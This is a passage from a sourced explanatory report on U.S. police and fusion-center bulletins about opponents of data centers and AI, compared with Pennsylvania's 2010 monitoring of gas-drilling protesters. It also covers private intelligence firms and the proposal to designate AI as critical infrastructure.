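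A victory for EPIC would help people in Philadelphia only indirectly. The Privacy Act applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover the city police's own files. It could cover a record that Homeland Security keeps about an identifiable opponent of data centers, even if the record began with a local tip. The Act is unlikely to cover the bulletin, because it protects records that contain a name or other identifier, and most of the people whose posts the analysts described are unnamed.

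## Pennsylvania's 2010 reports on opponents of gas drilling

In 2010 Pennsylvania officials sent intelligence about lawful protesters to the companies the protesters opposed. Nobody has reported that the Philadelphia police have done this. The protesters objected to drilling in the Marcellus Shale, a large rock formation that holds natural gas. Companies extract the gas by fracturing the rock ("fracking"), which many environmentalists say can poison water supplies. The Intercept mentioned the episode in its article on the data center bulletin. It is the closest precedent in the state, and it led to a federal ruling that applied *Tate* to intelligence shared with private companies.

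### The contract and the bulletins

The state Office of Homeland Security, part of the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency, hired the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response in October 2009 without competitive bids. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania Homeland Security director resigns amid intelligence-gathering controversy* (2010) puts the price at $103,000. Governor Ed Rendell at first said $125,000, which some accounts repeat. James Powers, the office's director and a retired Army Special Forces colonel, said other agencies were not giving him the local information he needed to protect nearly 4,000 sites.

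Michael Perelman, a former police officer from York, Pennsylvania, ran the Institute with Aaron Richman, a former police captain in Jerusalem, according to *Ex-police devised 'terror list' in Pennsylvania* (Bumsted and Conte, 2010). Their firm wrote bulletins that Powers's office sent out three times a week. As many as 800 people received the bulletins, which numbered 137 by late September 2010, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. Senate hearing learns officials raised red flags over intelligence contractor* (2010). Type Investigations (2013) reported that the recipients included gas companies' security directors, industry groups and public relations firms, as well as police and other officials.

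The Pennsylvania Office of Homeland Security's *Pennsylvania Intelligence Bulletin No. 131* (2010), dated 30 August, is 12 pages long and public in full. In it, the Institute's analysts gave the dates of four local hearings on drilling that they expected opponents to attend, three of them about proposed ordinances or zoning rules. They also listed a meeting of the Pennsylvania Forestry Association and a Philadelphia screening of *Gasland*, a documentary critical of drilling. They gave no reason to expect trouble at any of these events. The bulletin also listed Ramadan, the Jewish High Holidays, an anarchist gathering, and planned protests against a rodeo in Plymouth and a defense contractor in Upper Merion, two of the townships that later fought over Brian O'Neill's data centers.

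The analysts rated some events on a four-level threat scale. They rated a Philadelphia event against the deportation of Cambodian Americans "low". The event included short films and music, and the analysts expected that police would mainly manage the crowd. The scale had no rating for a harmless event, because it defined even "low" in terms of "hostile elements" with little intent or ability to act.

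Other ratings were harder to defend. State Senator Jim Ferlo said a bulletin had given a "low-to-moderate" threat rating to a gathering of Green Drinks, a social group he belonged to, which had invited a candidate for governor to speak. The monitoring also extended beyond environmentalists and the political left. PoliticsPA reported a "moderate" rating for a gun-rights rally and a taxpayers' protest organized by a state legislator. On the scale in Bulletin No. 131, "moderate" meant that an attack "might well be executed".

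### The evidence of a threat to gas drilling

Most of the passage on energy companies in Bulletin No. 131 came from an FBI bulletin of the previous week. The FBI predicted, with "medium confidence", that environmental extremists would keep committing crimes against the industry and might turn to more serious ones. It acknowledged that the industry had so far encountered "little more than vandalism, trespassing and threats", and said a lack of direct reporting kept its confidence from being higher. Fifteen years later, the Philadelphia analysts also stated medium confidence and made a similar admission.

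In ProPublica's *Do 'Environmental Extremists' Pose Criminal Threat to Gas Drilling?* (2010), Gary Tuma, a spokesman for Rendell, said the warning was based on five recent acts of vandalism at drilling facilities, including two in which someone reportedly fired a shotgun at a gas facility. But a State Police captain told the same reporter that his force had not identified any environmental extremists. Another spokesman for the governor said there was no evidence connecting drilling opponents with the vandalism, according to WHYY's *Pa. shale controversy sparks fear of violence*.

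Powers had a different reason for watching public meetings. Emptywheel's *When Political Activism Gets Treated as Potential Terrorism* quotes him as saying that when opponents of drilling attended, "their presence may spark something else". He did not want meetings to escalate into crime. He was guessing about what lawful attendance might lead to, and the shotgun incidents did not support his guess, since nobody had traced them to people who went to hearings.

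### How the bulletins became public

Virginia Cody, a retired Air Force officer who opposed drilling, lived near Scranton in an area with many new gas wells. A friend sent her copies of the bulletins. She told the public broadcaster WHYY, for *The story behind Pa.'s spying on activists*, that she suspected a hoax but posted them online anyway.

Powers then emailed her, apparently believing that she supported drilling. He wrote that his office wanted to continue "providing this support" to the natural gas industry's "stakeholders" without "feeding those groups fomenting dissent against those same companies". According to the ACLU, he also wrote that the bulletin was "solely meant for owners/operators & security personnel" at important infrastructure.

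The second remark is the better defense of what he did, because owners need to know if someone is shooting at their gas facilities. But a list of zoning hearings does little to protect a well and mainly helps a company prepare to argue with its opponents. Powers's phrase about "dissent" suggests that he saw little difference between the two kinds of help.

ProPublica reported on the leaked bulletin on 8 September 2010. Tuma defended it at first, saying it only raised local officials' awareness and accused nobody. Six days later *The Patriot-News*, a Harrisburg newspaper, reported on the monitoring, and Rendell called a news conference that evening.

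### The apology, the hearing and the resignation

Rendell apologized to the groups. He called protest a "God-given American right" and said he had ordered an end to the contract, but he did not plan to discipline anyone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rendell appalled by state's tracking of activists* (2010). But Perelman told senators two weeks later that his firm was still working under the contract, and Rendell eventually let it run until it expired at the end of October.

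Governor Rendell said he had learned of the matter only that day, but ProPublica had asked his office for comment the previous week. "I didn't know that he didn't know," Tuma said in ProPublica's *Pa. Governor Apologizes for Tracking Enviro Extremists but Questions Remain*. Rendell's policy chief had publicly questioned the Institute's work in July, and in August the State Police commissioner had complained to Rendell's chief of staff about contracting intelligence work to "amateurs". Several people close to Rendell therefore had reason to ask questions, though this doesn't prove that he knew.

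A state Senate committee held a hearing on 27 September. Its chair, Senator Lisa Baker, had already said she saw no justification for giving the information to private businesses. The most damaging testimony came from George Bivens, who ran criminal investigations for the State Police. He said he and his superiors had repeatedly warned Powers's office that the Institute's information was often inaccurate and almost always useless. In January the FBI had summoned the head of a State Police intelligence unit to explain how a false report of a terrorist threat to the King of Prussia mall had reached police on the West Coast. Bivens compared the bulletins to a supermarket tabloid and said troopers had wasted time on bogus leads. His criticism was difficult to dismiss as hostility to police work because he objected more to the inaccuracy of the information than to any threat to civil liberties.

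Powers told the senators that hiring the Institute had been "an error in judgment", and he apologized to anyone who felt the bulletins had infringed their rights. He still thought the information was useful. In testimony reported in WHYY's *Pa. security chief defends use of controversial bulletins*, he argued that a township police chief has no analysts or researchers and needs to know what is happening locally. This is a reasonable argument for telling the chief about an expected crowd, but it does not explain why the chief needed a threat rating or why a public relations firm needed the bulletin.

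Perelman denied spying on anyone. "We didn't track individuals, we didn't track groups," he said, Lincoln Daily News (2010) reported. He testified that his firm had collected and assessed information and passed it on. That may be an honest description of the work, but over the year the analysts had named dozens of groups and described their plans, which would have seemed to those groups much the same as being tracked.

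In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. homeland security chief to testify that tracking activists was 'error in judgment'* (2010), Jack Tomarchio, a former intelligence official at the federal Department of Homeland Security, argued that Powers was the victim of a misunderstanding and of agencies' failure to share information.

Rendell announced Powers's resignation on 1 October. On 13 October the governor's chief of staff, Steven Crawford, told the Senate committee that the state would stop outsourcing this work and hire five people to do it at the State Police intelligence center. The State Police and the emergency agency would also meet with the governor's office every two weeks. Crawford conceded that the bulletins "went too far" but said that the contract was legal and well intentioned and that there were never any watch lists, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rendell to overhaul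 intelligence gathering* (2010).

The reported changes affected who did the work and who supervised it. Crawford did not announce a rule on when analysts could list a lawful protest as a possible threat. Moving the work to the police probably made it more accurate, but it would not have prevented the 2025 bulletin, which came from an office inside a police department.

### The Gas Drilling Awareness Coalition's lawsuit

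The Gas Drilling Awareness Coalition, a citizens' group from Luzerne County, appeared in at least three bulletins. It sued Powers, Perelman and the Institute on the day of the Senate hearing. According to the complaint, as described by Courthouse News, the defendants had called the group's plan to hand out information at a community picnic "militant measures".

On 12 December 2011 Judge William Caldwell of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania allowed part of *Gas Drilling Awareness Coalition v. Powers et al* to continue. He applied the distinction from *Tate* and ruled that, because the bulletins had allegedly gone to people outside law enforcement, the coalition could pursue its claims that Powers had violated its freedom of speech and retaliated against it.

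Powers argued that the bulletins had gone only to law enforcement and, by accident, to one member of the public. Caldwell had to assume at this stage that the coalition's account was true. Powers's version was also doubtful because Tuma had told ProPublica that the state was sharing the information with energy companies. Powers also cited a federal law that provides for sharing with private companies that have security responsibilities. Caldwell still refused "at this time" to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

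The rest of the ruling was less favorable to the coalition. Caldwell would not forbid future surveillance, because the state had canceled the contract. He held that damage to a group's reputation does not violate due process unless the group also loses something else, such as its members' jobs. He also dismissed the Institute and Perelman from the case, because private contractors gathering information for a state are not ordinarily state actors under civil rights law. Protesters watched by a government contractor may therefore be able to sue only a government official.

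The state settled on 15 January 2015, more than four years after the coalition sued. It paid about $40,000 without admitting liability, according to Fox Business' *Pennsylvania agrees to pay $40,000 to gas drilling opposition group*. Gilna's *Pennsylvania State Security Firm Drops Terrorist Tag for Environmental Activists* reports that the emergency agency's director also signed a letter saying the agency had no reason to believe the coalition had ever been a "terrorist organization", and that the agency agreed to retrieve and destroy the bulletins that implied it was. In return, the coalition promised not to disparage the agency. The coalition's lawyer said it was still pursuing the Institute, according to Fox Business' *Gas drilling watchdog group settles lawsuit in Pennsylvania over terror watch list*, but no outcome has been reported.

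Because the case settled, no court decided whether Powers had broken the law. Caldwell's opinion does not bind other judges, unlike the appeals court's decision in *Tate*.

### How the 2010 and 2025 bulletins compare

| | 2010 bulletins | 2025 bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A private firm under a state contract | Unnamed analysts at a police fusion center |
| Evidence | Public, human and "closed-source" information, plus an FBI bulletin | News and journal articles, Homeland Security reports and online posts |
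| Named groups | Many, some with links to their websites | An anarchist blog; no campaign group reported |
| Lawful events | Hearings, rallies and a film screening, with dates and places | Protests and boycott calls in general; no dated event reported |
| Recipients | Police, other officials, gas companies, industry groups and public relations firms | Police agencies, through the fusion center network |
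| Known output | 137 bulletins in about a year | One bulletin of about three pages |
| Officials' reaction | Initial defense, then the governor's apology and the director's resignation | A police statement defending the Center's assessments |

The two cases are most alike in their reasoning. Powers worried about what the presence of drilling opponents at a meeting might "spark", and the Philadelphia analysts treated protest and complaints about bills as indicators of a greater threat. The FBI had been more careful in 2010, arguing that people who commit minor crimes sometimes go on to commit serious ones. That reasoning gives police far fewer people to watch than if they started with everyone who attends a zoning hearing.

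Like the Philadelphia police, the state office monitored social media. Emails released in November 2010 showed that it had followed the Twitter activity of law-abiding residents, according to the ACLU's *Pennsylvania Homeland Security Monitored Residents' Tweets* (2010).

The 2010 warning had a firmer basis in one respect, because someone had reportedly fired at gas facilities in Pennsylvania. No attack on a data center near Philadelphia is known from before December 2025. But the Institute's analysts exposed their subjects far more. A gas company could learn from their reports which groups opposed it and which hearing they would attend next. A reader of the 2025 bulletin could find the anarchist blog, but the quoted passages would not help anyone locate a residents' group in Plymouth Township. This part of the comparison is provisional because outsiders know the 2025 bulletin mainly through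 extracts.

The point that mattered most in court was the sharing of information outside law enforcement, and nobody has reported that the Center shared its bulletin that way. No one has found a message from Philadelphia like the one Powers sent to Cody either, so the 2010 case is a poor basis for accusing the Center of working on behalf of developers.

It also helped critics in 2010 that the State Police publicly criticized the Institute's work and that the governor could cancel its contract. Opponents of data centers lack these advantages because the Philadelphia police do the monitoring themselves.

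## Similar reports by other agencies in 2026

Other police intelligence offices were also writing about opposition to AI. On 26 May 2026, six days before The Intercept published the Philadelphia bulletin, Daniel Boguslaw reported in the magazine Wired on more than 1,000 pages of internal documents from the FBI, Homeland Security and fusion centers around the country. He found that analysts had begun to warn of "anti-tech violent extremism", meaning violence motivated by opposition to technology. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the phrase does not appear in the FBI's or Homeland Security's public guides to domestic extremism, so the category seems to be fairly new.

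The page count is easy to misread because the documents came from many offices, and the passages that other outlets have repeated from them would fill a page or two. Several offices clearly thought about the subject in much the same way as the Philadelphia analysts, but it is unclear how much time any of them spent on it.

### The documents reported by Wired

Analysts at the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau made the longest-range forecast. They wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, and that this "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and anti-tech violence, especially in big cities. The forecast is too vague to be of much use to a police commander. It also doesn't fit the record so far, because none of the known American attacks began as a protest that turned violent.

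The same New York bureau highlighted a more concrete case, the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group that held extreme beliefs about AI. Authorities have linked the group to several killings. Police have good reason to study such a case, but they can learn almost nothing from it about residents who show up to complain about a substation.

Fusion center analysts in western Pennsylvania wrote that "adversarial actors" might target American data centers. These included state-sponsored groups, criminals and extremists, including environmental extremists, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. The analysts thought such people might use the data centers to mine cryptocurrency, or set up front companies to gain access to American data. The Philadelphia analysts also worried about extremists exploiting data centers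 for information or money, but the worry makes more sense in the western Pennsylvania passage because criminals and foreign governments do steal data and computing power. Unlike the Philadelphia report, the passage doesn't mention protests or utility bills.

Analysts at the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, which covers the area where Seth Pendley had planned his bombing, warned about "anti-government, anti-authority violent extremists" attacking data centers and other infrastructure. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) reports that the analysts counted observing and photographing a data center as suspicious activity. *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, in The New American, a conservative magazine that is itself hostile to data centers, also lists threats, "testing/probing of security" and attempted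 intrusion.

These labels closely resemble the standard categories that American police use for suspicious activity reports, so the analysts probably copied them from existing guidance. The categories make some sense, since Pendley drew a map of his target, and an attacker might photograph a fence or test how quickly guards respond. But a resident who wants to show a zoning board how close the diesel generators are to a school will also take pictures from outside, and anyone may photograph a building from a public road. The list is of little use until an officer finds out why someone is taking pictures. The threshold for a suspicious activity report is so low that the resident could end up in one even if the officer never asks.

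Several fusion centers also monitored town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers. A column on Spill, quoting Wired, describes a March report in which the Northern Virginia center monitored lawful events and demonstrations by critics of technology. Police can have a good reason to monitor such events. After the shooting at Ron Gibson's home, for example, they might want to know when a local board was due to vote. They would need the date and a rough estimate of the crowd for that, but not a record of what anyone said. The accounts of the Wired documents do not make clear which kind of information the centers collected.

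Spencer Reynolds, a senior lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told Wired that agencies had long treated protest and even strong opinions as "precursors to violence". He called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and said that officers could read their own biases into vague or innocent behavior.

Homeland Security's own figures for 2018 support Reynolds's point about reliability, since very few of the tips that fusion centers vetted that year are known to have helped an FBI investigation. Reynolds also predicted "more surveillance and criminalization" of people who oppose the AI industry. More surveillance seems likely, but there is less evidence for criminalization, since nobody has reported an arrest or charge resulting from these documents.

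Mauro Lubrano has described gaps in the data on anti-technology violence, which also make research on the subject a weak basis for long-term forecasts. Analysts who use the label cannot say with much confidence how common such violence is or whether it is increasing.

Police also get such material from private firms. SITE, an intelligence company with law enforcement customers, circulated bulletins in January 2025 about a "neo-Luddite" server on the chat platform Discord. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) One user had apparently called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. Rita Katz, SITE's founder, told Wired that even "trolling remarks have an informative value" when they show the mood in communities linked to real violence. She also said her firm had seen a notable rise in online calls to sabotage data centers.

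Reynolds replied that firms like SITE try to extract intelligence from anonymous posters whose writing is "full of in-jokes, slang, different languages, vagueness". Katz's argument is more convincing for the Discord server, where someone was naming kinds of targets. But SITE also flagged a video by the media outlet More Perfect Union about how a Meta data center in Georgia had affected its neighbors. Wired found nothing in the video that advocated violence. An analyst who wanted to know what people were angry about that week could find out from the news without treating the video as threat intelligence.

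The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes that break federal law or threaten national security, and had no further comment. Like Sgt. Gripp's statement in Philadelphia, the FBI's statement does not cover reports about lawful critics, which an agency can write and send to police across the country without opening an investigation.

Boguslaw has sometimes described his findings more strongly than the quoted documents support. In Unruly Subjects' *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*, a podcast interview, he said these agencies now saw most Americans as "potentially a security threat", since seven in ten oppose a local data center. The New York analysts were writing about protests that turn violent, and the western Pennsylvania analysts about extremists, criminals and foreign states. Nobody has quoted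 an analyst who described seven in ten Americans as a threat. A better criticism is that the analysts gave officers no reliable way to distinguish the few dangerous opponents from the rest. Boguslaw also warned listeners against paranoia, arguing that people who stop organizing out of fear are doing what the authorities want.

### The Capitol Police report of April 2026

The U.S. Capitol Police, who protect members of Congress, have an Intelligence Services Bureau that was formed after the Capitol riot of January 2021. In April 2026, the bureau wrote a report on data centers and sent it to police organizations and fusion centers around the country. Its stated purpose was to inform police about "recent threats and attacks likely linked to grievances concerning data centers". The shooting at Gibson's home seems to have prompted the report. Klippenstein published extracts in May.

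Klippenstein quotes two violent posts from the report. One user, seemingly reacting to that shooting, wrote that there were "thousands more rounds where this comes from". The other wrote that they would rather have seen a shooting in the Senate than in a high school.

The bureau judged that neither comment was actionable and stated that it "is not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress". The Philadelphia analysts had also acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans in their area, but no outlet has reported that they marked any individual post as not actionable.

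Both posts were about shooting or threatening public officials, and the Capitol Police are responsible for protecting legislators. In this respect they chose better evidence than the Philadelphia police, who included complaints about electricity bills among their warning signs.

The bureau's forecast was weaker. Its analysts expected AI policies to keep drawing opposition, "increasing potential concerns for public officials". But opposition to a policy is normal in a legislature, and the danger to a member of Congress does not rise in proportion to the number of angry letters about utility bills. The analysts did note that people object to data centers because of rising energy costs, environmental damage, job losses and the possibility that the government would use AI to spy on Americans.

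Klippenstein accused the bureau of "spying on public opposition" and padding a weak case. He pointed out that it gave a full page to threats against Sam Altman, who holds no public office, and that it tied Pendley to Congress through his trip to Washington on the day of the riot. The complaint about padding is fair. The accusation of spying is harder to judge. The bureau must have read much lawful criticism to find the two violent posts, but the extracts do not show that it kept or shared any of that criticism.

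### NSPM-7 and its influence on local centers

Some critics see these reports as a result of NSPM-7, which President Trump issued on 25 September 2025. The memorandum calls for a national strategy under which the Justice Department and other federal agencies investigate and prosecute political violence. According to Gizmodo, it focuses particularly on groups tied to what it calls "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". The New American reports that this focus also includes "anti-Christian" beliefs.

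Gizmodo reports that the order directs agencies to pursue violence and pay special attention to groups with certain views, while The New American writes that the Justice Department must target people who hold those views. The New American's version would be much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment. The White House's position is closer to Gizmodo's account. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the memorandum was about people and entities engaged in organized political violence, and called the approach a "new law enforcement strategy".

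Critics have grounds for concern even under the White House's reading. An agency with limited staff will tend to look first at the people the president has described, and most people who dislike capitalism have never hurt anyone. The description also fits opponents of data centers poorly, since most Republicans in a Gallup poll were opposed too, and many of them presumably have nothing against capitalism.

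The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, so city police departments do not have to carry it out. Any influence on local centers is more likely to come through federal grants, shared intelligence or a wish to please Washington. In *Local Cops Echo Trump's "Terrorist Org" Attacks on Antifa*, an article for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found evidence that local analysts were following the president's lead. Three days before NSPM-7, Trump signed an executive order that purported to designate antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organization. About a month later, the Southeast Florida Fusion Center, part of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, sent out a confidential bulletin on antifa.

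The Florida analysts cited right-wing social media accounts among their sources. They described antifa as a "decentralized autonomous network of cells" that wanted to overthrow governments through violence. They called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal organization, its "legal representative". They warned that zines (small homemade magazines) could be used to recruit sympathizers, and that protesters wore inflatable animal costumes to soften antifa's image.

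Brendan McQuade, a University of Southern Maine professor who studies fusion centers, told Sledge that "the tone set by leadership is important" and that the FBI and the Florida center were responding to the same incentives. His explanation is persuasive for the Florida bulletin, which took up the president's subject and some of his language within weeks. There is stronger evidence that the antifa order influenced the local documents than that NSPM-7 did. According to Sledge, the documents drew on the order itself and on prosecutions that followed NSPM-7.

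Nothing public ties NSPM-7 to the Philadelphia bulletin. The analysts wrote the bulletin ten weeks after the memorandum but did not list the memorandum as a source. Neither the passages reporters have quoted nor The Intercept's article on the bulletin mentions it. The analysts cited a blog called Philly Anti-Capitalist, but it told readers to attack AI, which would have caught their attention under any president, and they also wrote about white supremacists. An instruction from a federal agency, or an analyst's email giving the memorandum as the reason for choosing the topic, would be evidence of a link.

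There is also evidence that interest in anti-tech sentiment predates NSPM-7. SITE was circulating its bulletins about the Discord server eight months before Trump signed the memorandum. None of the quoted passages from the documents Wired obtained cites the memorandum either. Wired did see the new label as part of the same political pattern, which may be right as a description of the mood in Washington.

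In May 2026, the White House adviser Sebastian Gorka released a counterterrorism strategy that ranked violent left-wing extremists among the top threats to the country, alongside drug cartels and Islamist terrorists. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told employees that the State Department was monitoring a new alliance of "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements", according to leaked documents that Klippenstein obtained. Both came after the December 2025 bulletin, so they could have influenced it only if officials had circulated the same ideas earlier, which nobody has reported.

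### Companies that sell or collect information about critics

Private firms were meanwhile selling research on opposition to AI. In articles for the magazine The American Prospect, Boguslaw described offerings from three of them. The earliest came from RANE Network, a risk intelligence company, which emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in March 2025 to propose a tailored assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment", covering its causes, the role of conspiracy theories, and what technology companies could do about it. There is no report that the commission bought it.

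In May 2026, RANE's analysts gave an online seminar on the backlash against technology. They described protests by artists, environmentalists, labor unions and laid-off workers, and said that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of turning to violent extremism. They also discussed monitoring "online chatter", because movements that begin online can grow quickly. RANE did not respond to Boguslaw's questions. RANE owns Stratfor, an intelligence firm whose leaked emails showed that it had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola.

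In June, Kroll, a large corporate investigations firm, advertised "risk intelligence" to data center operators on topics including "public controversy", labor tensions and activism. At the end of July, the online surveillance company Liferaft published an analysis of thousands of posts about AI executives and data centers. Its analysts saw a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric" and advised clients to watch it, "because it tracks with how movements organize".

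Liferaft's advice is weak because evidence of organizing does little to distinguish a bombing plot from a petition. People who want to win a zoning vote also have to coordinate. No known organization was behind the 2026 attacks, which makes coordination a particularly poor sign of danger.

The offerings Boguslaw quotes mostly cover public sentiment, though he calls these products "dossiers about critics", which suggests files on named people. A data center operator can legitimately use information about public sentiment, for example to decide where to build or how many guards to hire. But a firm that sells security services has a commercial reason to present unpopularity as a threat, and its reports can also reach public agencies.

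Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, does some of this work itself. According to Boguslaw, it advertised for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime, espionage by foreign states and "activism". In a podcast interview, one of its security managers said an outside service, Samdesk, had given about an hour's warning that protesters had moved up the time of a demonstration. The company rerouted a visiting executive to a hotel's service entrance. Another manager said the aim was to become "predictive and preventative".

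Anthropic did not respond to The American Prospect's request for comment. It had told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

The protest alert is the least troubling example. The company learned the time and place of a public event and kept an executive away from it, and nothing suggests that it needed to know who was going. The job posting is more worrying because it lists activism alongside terrorism as something to track and investigate. But one word in an advertisement is weak evidence of what the staff do, and Boguslaw's description of "an extensive monitoring system to keep tabs on activists" goes beyond his examples.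 The company could have removed much of the doubt by explaining what it meant by activism.

Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", the San Francisco Standard reported. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. This case is still easier to defend, because police would most want to hear about threats that combine a weapon with a named target. But Anthropic refused to show police his messages, citing its internal policy, so officers could hardly judge whether he had been serious.

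Companies can keep records that would get a police department into trouble, because the First Amendment restrains the government and neither Pennsylvania's intelligence statute nor 28 CFR Part 23 was written for a company's own security files. A developer could therefore list everyone who spoke against its project and pass selected names to a fusion center as tips. Police would then have to decide how far to trust a source with a financial interest in the dispute. In 2010, information went in the opposite direction when a Pennsylvania state office supplied gas companies with information about their opponents.

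On Unruly Subjects, Boguslaw gave an example of the kind of tip this could produce. He said Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a data center in Utah, had publicly called opposition to it a front for the Chinese Communist Party and claimed to have reported this to federal law enforcement. Boguslaw did not say whether any agency had acted on the claim.

### The proposal to make AI critical infrastructure

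In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, proposed closer cooperation between AI companies and the government. It wants the president to designate AI as "critical infrastructure", a legal term for systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. There are 16 such sectors, including energy and water. The AI sector would include AI models, the chips and data centers they run on, and the services that deliver them to customers.

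*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, is mainly about threats from foreign governments and hackers. An attacker could corrupt the data used to train a model, or steal the finished model. Because many other industries build on a few companies' models, one compromised model could spread faults through all of them. The report also covers physical attacks, citing Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and warning that the substations serving American data centers are often lightly guarded. Replacing a large transformer can take months or even years.

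They argue that no company can defend against a hostile state alone and that no federal agency has the job of helping. Two months earlier, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly noted that the data center industry lacks the designation, so no agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on it.

Under the proposal, a lead agency would coordinate security across the sector and help set standards. Intelligence agencies would assess the risks to AI and share their findings with companies "as permitted by law and regulation". Companies would have to report cyber incidents, and Congress could order audits of data centers' physical security. The proposal does not mention protesters or local opposition.

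In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) cited sources who said the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. He wrote that it would let companies and federal law enforcement share more information about American citizens. In another article, he argued that it would also encourage AI companies to influence which of their problems the government treats as threats to the nation.

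The claim about the proposal's main purpose is weak because Boguslaw does not name the sources, and a plan to spy on critics would not need to burden companies with mandatory incident reports or enforceable security standards. The more modest worry that companies would receive information about lawful opponents as a side effect deserves more attention. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designated industries can receive tailored, real-time threat intelligence. If a fusion center's warnings about boycotts and crowded hearings count as threat intelligence, AI companies could receive those too.

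Pennsylvania's experience in 2010 supports the worry. Natural gas was already part of a designated sector, energy, and James Powers's bulletins on protecting infrastructure still gave gas companies the dates of zoning hearings. Powers argued in court that federal law provides for sharing information with companies that have security responsibilities. An official who gave a developer the names of data center opponents might argue the same, and a formal designation would probably make that defense a little stronger.

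It may be a long time before anyone can test this. Hayden expected agencies to fight over who would lead the new sector, as they had when the space industry sought a designation. He also pointed to ANCHOR-CI, a newer Homeland Security program that lets the director of the federal cybersecurity agency add individual companies to an existing sector. An AI company could therefore gain some of the same access without a new designation. Industry groups were still pushing for the full designation in late November 2026. They could answer much of the criticism by supporting an explicit ban on giving companies intelligence about lawful protest.

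## What happened after publication

After The Intercept published the bulletin, the Philadelphia police defended the Center's assessments in a statement. From June to early December 2026, no outlet reported a hearing, lawsuit, records request or policy change over the bulletin. No outlet reported a comment on it from Mayor Cherelle Parker, Police Commissioner Kevin Bethel, the City Council or the ACLU of Pennsylvania either. Someone may have filed a records request, or the Center may have changed its internal rules, without making it public.

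In 2010, Governor Rendell apologized within a week of the first news report on the gas drilling bulletins. Part of the difference may be that dozens of groups could find their own names in those bulletins and demand an explanation.

Council members publicly questioned Bethel in June about how officers had responded to events during Pride on 7 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. There is no report that anyone asked about data centers.

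### The Council's oversight of police surveillance

The Council had taken some interest in police technology before the bulletin became public. Three members took part in a hearing on artificial intelligence on 15 October 2025. According to Billy Penn (2025), the police confirmed after the hearing that they use facial recognition through a state police network and the Center for "limited, legally authorized investigations". The Center's analysts finished their data center bulletin seven weeks later.

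At a budget hearing in April 2026, Councilmember Rue Landau, who chairs the committee on technology, and Council President Kenyatta Johnson asked Bethel to commit to an annual report on the department's 21 drones. Police had sent them out nearly 8,000 times in parts of the city and wanted to expand the program citywide within four years. Landau objected that the program had begun with a donation from a nonprofit, the Philadelphia Police Foundation, and so had not needed approval from the Council or the public.

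Bethel hesitated, then agreed, though he wanted to discuss the report's contents with members. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police to produce annual report for city officials on drone use* adds that Boston and some other cities require annual reports on police surveillance tools in general. Philadelphia had no such requirement for its drones.

The promised report would not cover the Center's reading of social media. Even a rule like Boston's might not cover all of it, because an analyst can read public posts in an ordinary web browser and the police may have no special tool to declare. The April hearing showed that the Council can get a commitment from the commissioner by asking for one in public, but nobody is known to have asked for one about the bulletin.

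### The rally and the campaign for a moratorium

On 14 September 2026, a coalition called No Data Centers in Philly rallied outside City Hall and demanded a three-year moratorium on building data centers in the city. WHYY's *Philadelphia protesters demand city leaders prevent data center development* (2026) put the crowd at about 100. DuChene's *Data Center Opponents Stage Halloween Protest at City Hall* (2026) later put it at "200-some". About a dozen groups, including the Clean Air Council and Philly Thrive, backed the campaign, according to FOX 29's *Philadelphia residents launch ‘No Data Centers in Philly’ campaign*.

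Nobody has proposed a hyperscale data center in Philadelphia, but the organizers want a moratorium because, they argue, a new law may come too late once a developer has applied. DuChene explains that residents of Upper Merion and other towns campaigned for strict local rules, then learned that the rules did not apply to projects already filed. Hannah Sassaman of the People's Tech Project, one of the groups at the rally, said that without a moratorium a developer "could break ground today".

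Johnson did not commit to a moratorium. His office said that day that nobody had introduced legislation or a resolution on the subject, according to 6abc's *Activists rally at City Hall, demand Philadelphia data center moratorium* (2026).

Two days after the rally, Parker signed an executive order creating a task force on data centers. PhillyVoice's *Task force to evaluate potential impacts of data centers in Philly* (2026) reports that the task force will make recommendations on possible sites, the placement of buildings and limits on their size. Its deadline is 30 June 2027. The mayor said the city needed to understand the facts and hear residents' concerns before considering any major proposal.

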